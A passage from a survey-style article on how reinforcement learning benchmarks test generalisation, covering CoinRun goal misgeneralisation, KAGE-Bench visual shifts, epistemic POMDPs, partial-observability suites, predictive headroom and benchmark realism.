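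The experiment did not test zero-shot transfer either, because each learning method trained a fresh model for every intersection. The scores therefore measure how reliably the method learns, not whether a trained policy can handle a new intersection. Still, using a single test context causes the same problem in both kinds of evaluation.

The team found similar reversals in familiar control exercises, using CARL to vary the physics:

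| Task | Contexts | Result on the standard context | Result across all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 576 | Four methods tie with perfect scores | PPO is best, then TRPO, DQN and ARS |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 180 | TRPO looks best | SAC is best |
| Running with a simulated "half-cheetah" | 120 | PPO beats TD3 | TD3 beats PPO |

In the pole task, even the learning algorithm PPO reached the best possible score in only 61% of contexts, and all four methods performed poorly in nearly 17%.

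These new rankings also depend on how the contexts are weighted. The contexts were all the combinations of a few chosen values, and each counted equally. A third of the pole contexts had gravity of 0.1, about a hundredth of the Earth's. An engineer building machines for use on Earth would have little reason to give those contexts so much weight.

Testing every context can take a lot of computation, especially if each requires a new model. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend grouping contexts with similar features, testing one from each group and giving it the weight of the whole group. In the traffic study, testing about half the intersections this way gave reasonably accurate estimates. That is a modest reduction in testing, and the method requires a description of each context, which a seed does not provide.

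### The moved coin

Testing an agent on a large and varied set of seeds can still fail to reveal what it has learned if all the levels share a feature. In every level of CoinRun, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that runs to the right and an agent that looks for the coin will earn the same reward, however many levels they play.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated the two. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them in levels with the coin at a random spot within reach. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal. Falling into the first pit would have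 been a capability failure instead.

The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, because the coin had always stood next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. Oddly, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned to respond to something different from the part that chooses its actions.

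When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. The survey classifies this as extrapolation, and a standard agent managed it once the coin was no longer always at the very end of the level.

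An ordinary success rate can hide the problem because an agent often runs into the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

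*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how training can allow this. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent. The theorem doesn't imply that training will do so, so it is consistent with the success of the 2% remedy.

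An alternative is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return is far below the best possible return. If the agent ignores the coin, levels with a moved coin have high regret and so appear more often. In grid-world experiments, these methods misgeneralised less than training on randomly drawn levels, though they did not always avoid the problem. The approach works only if the simulator can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent has learned, and the original CoinRun generator cannot.

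A single test of this kind may not reveal much about agents in general. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined the same question with 108 maze agents and 276 pairs of objects in controlled shapes and colours. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, although the effect varied between individual shapes and colours. Agents trained on one object and then another also often remained drawn to features of the first. The goal an agent pursues can therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the contexts of its latest task.

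### KAGE-Bench: changing one visual factor at a time

*KAGE-Bench*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, changes only what the agent sees, whereas moving the coin changes what the agent has to do. It uses a platform game in which a character has to travel to the right, with 93 adjustable parameters that include the background, the lighting and the character's appearance. Each of its 34 tests pairs a training setting with a test setting that differs in a single visual parameter, while the physics and rewards stay the same.

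The paper proves that for an agent without memory, a change in appearance amounts to a change in behaviour. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image on the screen and a the action. The visual setting v determines which image each state produces. The agent chooses its action from the image alone, so its probability of taking action a in state s is

π_v(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O_v(o | s), with the sum over all images o

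where O_v(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o. Suppose the character stands at the edge of a pit. The agent jumps with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.10 when it is purple. Changing the background then has exactly the same effect as keeping it black and swapping the agent for one that jumps only 10% of the time. The expected return is the same either way, and so is the distribution of any other measure of the agent's path, such as the distance it covers.

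Any drop in performance must therefore come from the agent's response to the new images. The proof doesn't explain why the network responds as it does, and it doesn't cover agents that use memory.

The main experiments used PPO with a standard image-processing network, with ten training runs of 25 million steps for each pair. An episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490 units of distance, when an ideal run covers about 500. These are the averages for the six groups of tests, with each drop given as a percentage of the training value:

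| What changes | Pairs | Success rate in training setting | Success rate in test setting | Drop in success | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 21% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4% |
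| Appearance of the character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2% |

The distance column shows that a measure of partial progress can hide failure. When the test images had darkened edges, the character travelled only 2.2% less far but succeeded 80% less often. This is partly because the threshold for success is high, so a run that stops slightly early counts as a failure. Return has a similar weakness because it mainly rewards forward movement, with deductions for jumping, standing still and using time.

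The success rate is not reliable on its own either. A fixed policy that always moves right and jumps succeeds in 59% of episodes, which is more than the trained agents in five of the six test groups and about the same as in the sixth. But its return is about −5,000, far below that of trained agents, because the reward penalises jumping. *KAGE-Bench* therefore recommends reporting success and return together.

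The group averages also conceal large differences. In the background group, agents that trained on a plain black background lost between 92% and 99% of their success rate, while agents in the other five pairs lost at most 19%. The average of 53.3% describes neither set of results, and a different mix of pairs would have changed it. In another test, a crowd of 27 kinds of distracting character had no effect on success, but seven shapes identical to the agent's own character cut it by 92%. The number and novelty of the objects seem to have mattered less than whether the agent could confuse them with its own character.

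The benchmark also gives a clear example of context efficiency. Agents trained on only black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success rate when tested on purple, lime and indigo ones, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. Training on two more colours prevented most of the loss, even though the test colours were new to both groups.

The exact figures warrant caution because the researchers recorded the highest value that each measure reached at any point in a training run, including on the test setting. These peaks show what an agent could achieve if someone knew when to stop training, but a person deploying it would not have the test scores needed to decide that. For this reason, Mráz and Biedenkapp report the final agent's results instead.

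The researchers chose the pairs after a trial run with the same type of PPO agent, so a different agent might find other changes harder. They acknowledge that the order of the six groups is not a universal ranking of difficulty. In follow-up tests on eight of the hardest pairs, hiding random patches of the training images behind coloured blocks improved the results on seven, but large gaps remained.

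### What random generation adds

Designers can only provide settings for factors they have thought of. Random generation can produce awkward arrangements that nobody planned, and Kirk and colleagues think it is often the only good way to create a wide variety of layouts.

Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when factors change together. The distance the cart needs to coast to a stop is proportional to 1/(μg). Halving either the friction coefficient μ or gravity g doubles that distance, and halving both quadruples it. If the track has room for three times the usual distance, a cart that relies on coasting will pass both single-factor tests but run off the end when both factors are halved.

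Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten factors with five values each produce almost ten million contexts. A random sample can include many of the combinations that single-factor tests would leave out. If the benchmark records the value of every factor, a researcher can look for patterns among the failures and then confirm a suspected cause by changing that factor alone.

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation with direct control. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, generates its floor plans at random but lets the researcher control the visual features. MiniHack lets the researcher specify as much of a level as necessary and leave the rest to chance. A similar version of CoinRun would generate the terrain from a seed and let the researcher set the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues had to add that setting themselves.

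## Why does partial observability matter, and how can one tell whether a benchmark tests it?

A researcher who can set the coin's position or the cart's friction also has to decide whether the agent can see it. If the friction is hidden, an agent with memory can infer it from how the cart moved after earlier pushes.

A benchmark can hide a value without requiring the agent to cope with missing information. The value may hardly affect the best action, or the agent may be able to infer it from what it currently sees. In either case, a good score is weak evidence of how well the agent copes.

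### What an agent can lack

The cart agent can lack information for three different reasons:

| What the agent lacks | Example | Would unlimited training contexts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the state | The speedometer is broken | No, the speed is still missing |
| Part of the context | There is no friction sensor | No, the friction is still missing |
| Knowledge of how new contexts behave | All sensors work, but this friction and load never came up together in training | Yes |

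The agent has to keep estimating the speed because it changes from step to step, but one good estimate of the friction is enough because it stays the same for the whole trip. In the last row, the agent has every relevant reading, but it learned from a limited set of floors and loads and may have generalised wrongly to others.

A task can combine these problems. *NASimJax* (2026) is a framework for training agents to do penetration testing, which means attacking a computer network to find its weaknesses. In its formal model, each episode has its own context, and the agent sees only part of the state even when that context is fixed.

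### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a lack of training is mathematically the same problem as partial observability. They illustrate this with a guessing game. In each episode, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. Each wrong guess loses the agent one point, and it keeps guessing until it is right or has used 20 guesses. The agent trains on 10,000 pictures and then plays with new ones.

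Nothing is hidden in the usual sense, because the agent sees the whole picture and each picture has one correct label. An agent that knew every label would simply give the right answer at once. With a finite training set, the problem changes as follows:

1. Many labelling rules agree with all the training pictures but disagree about some new ones. In general, many possible environments M are consistent with the training data D.
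2. Some of these environments are more plausible than others. The posterior distribution P(M | D) gives the probability of each one in light of the data.
3. Suppose that each episode takes place in an environment drawn from this distribution, and that nobody tells the agent which one it is.
4. The agent then sees the state but not the environment. Since the environment stays fixed during the episode, it plays the same role as a hidden context, and the problem is a POMDP.

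Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and not from chance events in the game. A policy's expected return in it is

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π), with the sum over all environments M consistent with the data

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in environment M. This is also the return one should expect from the policy at test time, given what the training data show. The policy that generalises best, on this evidence, is therefore the one that solves the epistemic POMDP.

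Suppose that, for one new picture, the agent's training supports "t-shirt" with probability 0.64 and "coat" with probability 0.36. These are the expected returns of three strategies:

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "t-shirt" | 0.36 × (−20) | −7.2 |
| Guess at random each time, "t-shirt" with probability 4/7 | −(0.64 × 3/4 + 0.36 × 4/3) | −0.96 |
| Guess "t-shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.36 × (−1) | −0.36 |

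The best strategy is a process of elimination, which requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. Without memory, the agent does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its plausibility. This minimises the expected number of wrong guesses, given that an agent that picks label i with probability q each time makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average when i is correct. Here the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7.

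Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn either of the better strategies. It can learn the label of every training picture, and an agent that gives one fixed answer per picture then scores a perfect 0. An agent that would try another label after a mistake also scores 0, because it never makes one. Standard algorithms treat the game as an MDP, in which some fixed, memoryless policy is always optimal, and they tend to find a policy of that kind.

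Higher accuracy makes this failure rarer but not less severe. An agent that never changes its guess for a picture, and is right on 99% of new pictures, loses only 0.2 points on average with a limit of 20 guesses. With a limit of 1,000, it would lose 10 points on average, more than the roughly 9 points lost by an agent that picked among ten labels at random.

Ghosh's 2021 article, also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same failure in mazes. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so it needs no memory to follow the shortest path. But if it misjudges a new maze and walks into a wall, the picture stays the same, and a fixed policy will keep walking into the wall until time runs out. This could help explain Keshari's result in Heist, where trained agents that always took their most probable action did far worse than random play.

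In most tasks nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP, an algorithm that learns from random resamples of the training levels. LEEP generalised better than the standard algorithm PPO in four Procgen games. They call LEEP a crude approximation, and its success doesn't show how much of Procgen's generalisation gap comes from this kind of uncertainty. The theory also relies on the agent's beliefs being reasonable. If the posterior gives very little probability to contexts like those in the test, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP may still do badly.

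Later work applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) begins with a choice between two slot machines. All the recordings come from the first machine, which pays out half the time. Many offline methods penalise uncertain actions, and with a large enough penalty the agent never tries the second machine. An agent trained on the posterior tries it briefly and then settles on the better machine. This agent earns slightly less than the cautious one if the second machine is worse, and much more if that machine is better. Across 33 standard datasets, the paper's full algorithm performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and beat the best previous results on seven.

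Memory can therefore help in a zero-shot test even if the environment is fully observable, so a benefit from memory doesn't prove that the benchmark hides relevant information about its states or contexts. One way to check is to add training contexts, which should shrink the part of the benefit that comes from limited training but not the part that comes from information missing from the observations.

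### How much do agents lose?

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) measures how much worse zero-shot agents perform when they are missing information. "Zero-shot" here means that the agent must perform a task with a new reward function without further training. The agent first learns from reward-free recordings of a simulated robot. It then receives up to 10,000 recorded situations, each with a reward attached, which describe the new task.

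FB, the main method studied, has a forward model that predicts where a policy will lead and a backward model that turns the rewarded examples into a description of the task. Missing information can harm the forward model, which makes the agent misjudge the consequences of its actions, or the backward model, which may lead it to pursue the wrong task.

In the first experiment, Jeen and colleagues either added random noise to the robot's readings or blanked them out 20% of the time. They compared ordinary FB with a version that received the last four observations and actions and a version with a learned memory. As a reference, they trained ordinary FB on complete, accurate readings:

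| Robot and disturbance | No memory | Last four steps | Learned memory | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, blanked | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Quadruped, blanked | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Walker, blanked | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |

Without memory, the agent scored less than half the reference value in five of the six cases. Learned memory almost eliminated the loss for the Quadruped but didn't help the Cheetah at all. This memory was a GRU, a fairly simple recurrent network that updates a summary of the past at each step. Replacing it with a transformer or a more recent kind of sequence model lowered performance, and in some versions training collapsed.

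The second experiment hid part of the context. The agents learned from robots whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values. They then controlled robots with normal values (interpolation) or doubled ones (extrapolation), without being told which. With normal values, the agent without memory scored 476 on the Cheetah and 637 on the Walker, essentially the same as the references of 474 and 637. Memory helped only on the Quadruped, raising the score from 551 to 767. With doubled values, memory helped much more, raising the score from 369 to 586 on the Cheetah and from 333 to 704 on the Quadruped.

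The Cheetah's score of 586 is higher than the reference agent's 516, so the reference is not an upper limit. The reference agent learned from recordings of the heavier robot, and Jeen and colleagues suspect that those recordings covered fewer situations because the heavy robot was hard to move. They took each score from the point in training where the average was highest, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

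The interpolation results show that an agent can sometimes manage without knowing a hidden context. A benchmark that tested only the Cheetah and the Walker with normal values would hide two physical quantities that the agent had no need to infer.

### Eight forms of partial observability

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, object that most algorithms for partial observability face only simple versions of it, such as added noise or missing velocities. They distinguish eight common forms:

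| Form | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Exact readings | Balancing a pole with inaccurate sensors |
| Visual occlusion | Things that are out of sight | Walking through a maze |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The condition or location of objects | A rover that has to test rocks and remember which are good |
| Spatial uncertainty | Its own position, or a map | Finding a goal from a first-person view |
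| Moment features | Positions or velocities | Controlling a walking robot without velocity readings |
| Unknown opposition | The policies of other agents | A game against an unfamiliar opponent |
| Episode nonstationarity | What has changed since the last episode | A maze with a new start and goal, or a new Procgen level |
| Needle in a haystack | A long random sequence it saw earlier | Repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards |

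The list isn't meant to be complete, and one environment can fall under several headings. The headings also don't follow the distinction between state and context. Episode nonstationarity is the closest to hidden context, although an opponent with a fixed policy would count too. Most of the other headings concern the state, and no heading describes the uncertainty left by a finite training set.

Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, omits some forms of partial observability. They exclude needle-in-a-haystack tasks because these mainly test how much an agent can memorise, and they leave unknown opponents to multi-agent benchmarks. POBAX also has no tasks in the noisy features category. Tao and colleagues point out that agents without memory already do well in the usual noisy tasks.

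POBAX covers more kinds of missing information than the masked control tasks or Atari, but it was not designed to measure generalisation. Its published results are average returns during training, with no separate set of test contexts. To study zero-shot transfer, a researcher would have to hold back some of its mazes or rock layouts for testing.

### Memory improvability

Covering many forms of partial observability is of little use if agents don't need the missing information. Tao and colleagues therefore propose testing whether an environment is memory-improvable, meaning that an agent with more state information outperforms a similar agent with less. The lower score is the floor and the higher score is the ceiling. If an agent with memory scores above the floor, it has probably recovered some of the missing information.

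In T-Maze, a simple and classic memory test, the agent learns at the start of a corridor whether the reward is up or down, and has to choose at the far end. The right choice gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. An agent that sees the answer throughout can always earn 4, before discounting. If the answer is shown only at the start, an agent without memory has to guess, and averages (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95.

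Battleship shows why the choice of ceiling matters. The agent fires at squares on a ten-by-ten grid until it has sunk four ships that occupy 14 squares in total. Each shot costs a point, and sinking the last ship earns 100. Tao and colleagues describe three levels of information:

- The agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
- The agent sees a grid with all its previous hits and misses. They call this "perfect memory", because remembering the past could not add anything.
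- The agent also sees the ships.

In Battleship, an agent that sees the ships can sink them in 14 shots and score 86. An agent that can't see them couldn't reliably match this even with perfect memory, because its earlier shots don't show where the untouched ships are. The difference between the first level and the third therefore overstates how much memory could improve the score, and the score with perfect memory is a fairer ceiling. In POBAX, the ceiling for Battleship comes from a program that works out the best shots from the hits and misses so far.

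In other environments the designers had to create a gap. Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, was already partially observable, but the designers hid more by covering the part of the screen that lists the agent's possessions. For the ceiling, they used an agent that could see the list.

Tao and colleagues tested three algorithms with memory on POBAX, with 30 training runs each, and all three scored between the floor and the ceiling. Results on an earlier benchmark, POPGym, had suggested that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tuning, since many earlier studies left their algorithms at the default settings. An environment can therefore fail the test either because the missing information is useless or because nobody has trained the agents well.

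### When agents with less information do better

In masked control tasks, a simulated robot has to walk or run while researchers withhold either its positions or its velocities. Surprisingly, Tao and colleagues found that an agent with partial readings and a recurrent network outperformed an agent with full readings and no memory more often than not. For example, the recurrent agent did better in the position-only versions of Walker and the four-legged Ant.

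Memory can't give an agent more information than the full state contains, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being easier to train. Other technical choices also affect results. In the velocity-only version of Walker, wider networks scored higher. In one maze, the agent generally learned better when it gathered the same amount of experience from 256 parallel copies of the environment instead of 64.

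Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, offer a way to separate these effects. They built ten games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same rules, actions and image format. They then define two quantities:

Observability gap = J(memory, full) − J(memory, partial)

Memory bias = J(memory, full) − J(no memory, full)

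The first is what the missing information costs an agent with memory. The second is how much adding memory changes the score when nothing is missing. Subtracting one from the other gives

J(memory, partial) − J(no memory, full) = memory bias − observability gap

An agent with memory and partial information scores higher than a memoryless agent with full information whenever the memory bias is larger than the observability gap. Suppose the memoryless agent scores 60 with full information, while the agent with memory scores 80 with full information and 70 with partial information. The memory bias is 20 (80 − 60) and the observability gap is 10 (80 − 70), so the agent with partial information beats the memoryless one by 10 points.

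Wang and colleagues trained seven types of memory on their games and found that the memory bias differed between types. One type can therefore outscore another in a partially observable game without being better at recovering the missing information. In two of the games, larger memories tended to reduce the observability gap but worsen the memory bias.

They also found that the agents' estimates of future reward in the fully observable games depended on screens from much earlier in the episode, even though only the current screen is relevant. This weakness matters for generalisation because an unfamiliar observation can stay in the agent's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards. An agent with memory might cope well with a hidden context but react badly to a strange background that it passed a hundred steps ago.

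The only masked tasks in POBAX are the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah, which passed the test of memory improvability. In the final results for these two tasks and the rover tasks, the ceiling comes from a recurrent agent, because it performed better, while the floor comes from an agent without memory. The gap between floor and ceiling therefore includes any memory bias as well as the value of the missing information. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing recurrent agents given full readings with recurrent agents given partial ones.

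### Predictive headroom

One can also check whether a hidden context matters without training agents. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, ask how much better one could predict the next state if one knew the context, and call this improvement predictive headroom. The measure is meant for research on world models, networks that learn to predict what an environment will do next. Researchers often vary masses or forces between episodes to test whether such a model benefits from estimating the context.

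Suppose a hidden wind always blows the agent one square to the left in context L and one square to the right in context R. A standard way to score a prediction is the log loss, which is −ln p if the prediction gave probability p to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. Anyone who knows the context predicts the move with certainty and has a loss of ln 1 = 0. Without the context, the best prediction depends on how likely each wind is:

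| Probability of L and R | Expected loss without the context | Value of knowing the context |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.693 nats |
| 95% and 5% | −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 | 0.199 nats |

The wind is just as strong in both rows, but in the second there is less left to find out.

The general formula averages this value over everything that happened in a set of recorded episodes. Let d(c, s, a) be the share of recorded steps with context c, state s and action a, and let T_c(s′ | s, a) be the probability of next state s′ in context c. The best prediction without the context is the mixture

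T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ d(c | s, a) T_c(s′ | s, a), with the sum over contexts c

and the headroom is

Headroom = Σ d(c, s, a) Σ T_c(s′ | s, a) ln [T_c(s′ | s, a) / T̄(s′ | s, a)]

where the outer sum covers all contexts, states and actions, and the inner one all next states. Information theorists call this the conditional mutual information between the context and the next state, given the current state and action.

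Headroom can be low for two reasons. The contexts may lead to similar outcomes in the places the agent visits, or the agent's current state may already reveal the context. Smirnov and colleagues illustrate both with a hidden wind in an empty room from the Minigrid suite. Their predictor knows the agent's exact position and direction, whereas a standard Minigrid agent sees only the cells near it. When the agent walks along the wall that the wind blows towards, the wall stops it from drifting, so knowing the wind helps the predictor little. When the agent crosses open floor, it drifts with the wind, and after a while its position reveals the wind's direction.

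To tell the two reasons apart, Smirnov and colleagues calculate three numbers. The fixed measure averages over a standard set of states and actions and weights the contexts as the benchmark draws them. The matched measure keeps those weights but uses the states and actions that the agent actually visited. The visited measure, which is the headroom itself, also takes into account which contexts are likely given the current state. They applied all three to 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments:

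| Environment | What is hidden | Fixed | Matched | Visited (headroom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Strength and direction of the wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | Probability, up to 0.9, that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | Which of four corners pulls on a moving object | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, the first drop (29%) comes from where the agent spent its time, and the second (88%) comes mostly from the evidence in its position. In Attractor, the first two numbers are equal because the choice of corner shifts the object's movement by the same amount everywhere. But the pull builds up speed in one direction, and the predictor receives the object's position and speed, so only 11% of the value is left to gain.

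Resistance has a similar headroom to the other two for a different reason. Knowing the failure rate gains little, about 0.15 nats, even when an action would have an effect. Four of the seven Minigrid actions, such as picking something up, do nothing in an empty room, and walking into a wall does nothing either, so nobody could tell whether those actions had failed. Averaged over all positions, directions and actions, the gain falls to 0.062 nats.

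If the low headroom in Wind and Attractor comes from evidence in the state, removing the evidence should raise it. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by periodically moving the agent to a random state without changing the context:

| Reset | Wind | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | Not tested |
| Position only, every 10 steps | Not applicable | 0.143 |

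In Attractor, resetting only the position had little effect because the agent could still tell the force's direction from the object's speed. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they do not completely isolate the effect of the evidence. That may be why Wind with frequent resets reached 0.723, above its earlier matched value of 0.620.

Widening the range of winds or masses may not make a benchmark a stronger test of context inference, because a stronger wind also leaves stronger evidence. Smirnov and colleagues advise looking first at the matched measure. If it is low, the designer should change the perturbation or the places the agent visits. If it is high but the headroom is low, the state may be revealing the context, or one context may dominate the data, as in the 95% example. Such dominance can arise by accident if episodes last longer in some contexts than in others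 and every recorded step counts equally.

The evidence so far comes from three small artificial environments whose transition probabilities the researchers knew exactly. For a real robot, they would have to estimate them. The actions were also random, and a trained agent would visit other states, so its headroom would have to be measured separately. The measure covers only one step ahead, but a slight difference in friction may be almost undetectable from one step to the next and still determine whether the cart stops on the mark.

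### Where the two tests disagree

Memory improvability compares the returns of trained agents, while predictive headroom measures information about transitions and requires no trained agent. An environment can pass one test and fail the other.

T-Maze has a large gap in returns but no headroom. Knowing whether the reward is up or down would double the agent's average reward, but it would not improve a prediction of the next state, because the reward's location does not affect where each action takes the agent. Smirnov and colleagues assume that rewards do not depend on the context, so their measure cannot detect hidden goals.

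Conversely, an environment can have high headroom but give agents no reason to infer the context. Suppose the cart carries a flag whose direction the agent can see, and a hidden context determines whether the flag swings left or right at each step. Knowing the context would greatly improve predictions of the flag's direction but wouldn't change the best way to push the cart.

Returns also depend on how well the agents learn, so returns alone can mislead about whether information is useful. Mráz and Biedenkapp's two-legged walker earned lower returns when it knew the position of its load, probably because of overfitting. Training in more contexts could change that result even if the load affected the walker in the same way.

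For hidden contexts, the most direct test compares two agents with the same memory network, only one of which sees the context. Suites such as CARL make this easy because the researcher can show or hide each quantity. If the agent that sees the context does no better, the headroom can help explain why. If headroom is low, the context probably has little effect on the next state, or the state already reveals it. If headroom is high, the context does affect the next state, but either the best actions stay the same or the agent has not learned to use the context.

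## What makes a benchmark realistic, and can realism be measured?

Jayawardana and colleagues gave IntersectionZoo and a football video game the same full mark for realism. A single mark is hard to interpret, because "realistic" can make at least four different claims:

| Claim | What it would mean for the cart | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is one that people need done | A warehouse needs carts that stop at a loading bay | Find someone who would use a good policy |
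| Contexts occur as often as in the real world | Heavy loads make up the same share of trips as in the warehouse | Compare the context distribution with records |
| The simulated dynamics match measurements | After the same pushes, the real and simulated carts stop in the same place | Compare simulated motion or scores with real ones |
| The constraints are those of deployment | Commands arrive late, the speedometer is noisy and the cart must not hit the shelves | Compare the rules of the test with the conditions of use |

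A suite can meet one of these four claims and fail another. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of simulated practical tasks, such as running a dam or trading currencies. One task is to operate a lift in an office building at the end of the working day. People need this done, but the simulated passengers arrive by a Poisson process, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. In a real office, a meeting might end and send ten people to the lift at once. The agent also receives the exact number of people waiting on each floor, which the controller of an ordinary lift with call buttons wouldn't have. The task is simplified on purpose, because a small problem suits algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Another task, managing the battery of a local power grid, uses real-world datasets, so the claims need checking task by task.

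The Real-World RL suite has almost the opposite profile, because it adds delays and faulty sensors to standard exercises such as swinging a pole upright. Salaorni and colleagues point out that suites of this kind simulate some difficulties of real tasks without addressing real problems directly.

### The challenges of real-world reinforcement learning

The Real-World RL suite grew out of a list of nine challenges that make reinforcement learning hard to use in practice. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the list, and Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, ran experiments on all of them except explainability. The list concerns practical use in general, and some items have little to do with generalisation. The second column below is not part of the original list:

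| Challenge | Bearing on generalisation |
|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from few samples | Strong: little data usually means few training contexts |
| Delays in sensors, actions or rewards | Some: the delay may differ between training and use |
| Large state and action spaces | Some: there are more irrelevant details to rely on by mistake |
| Constraints that the system must not violate | Some: a policy that is safe in training may be unsafe in a new context |
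| Partial observability and non-stationarity | Strong: hidden or changing physical properties act as contexts |
| Several objectives, or poorly specified ones | Some: the policy may strike a worse balance in a new context |
| Choosing actions quickly enough | Little |
| Learning offline from existing logs | Strong: the logs cover only conditions that the old controller met |
| Policies that operators can understand | Little, though it helps to explain failures |

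For the fifth challenge, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks with normal physics, then changed properties such as pole length or ground friction. In many cases the trained policy failed completely. This is in effect a zero-shot test with a single training context.

They also combined mild versions of most of the challenges. In the easy version of the pole task, actions and observations arrive three steps late, sensors occasionally stick or drop out, and the pole's length varies by up to 10% between episodes. On their own, the easy versions left agents close to the best possible performance. Together they did not, as these average returns for one of the two algorithms show:

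| Task | No challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Separate tests would have suggested that the agents could cope with real conditions. But the agents were trained and tested under the same conditions, so the drops in the table aren't generalisation gaps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose this setup on the grounds that a real system has no separate training environment. This constraint is realistic, but a benchmark that copies it has no held-out contexts.

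The ranges of the contexts were chosen to create levels of difficulty, not to match how often the contexts occur in the real world. For the humanoid, even the easy version draws joint damping from between 0.6 and 0.8, although the default is 0.1.

### Natural images and video

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) made an early attempt to put real data into benchmarks. They objected that the original code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, whereas a robot's stereo camera can produce over 10 megabytes per second. To get some of that complexity without the cost of robots, they used existing collections of photographs and videos.

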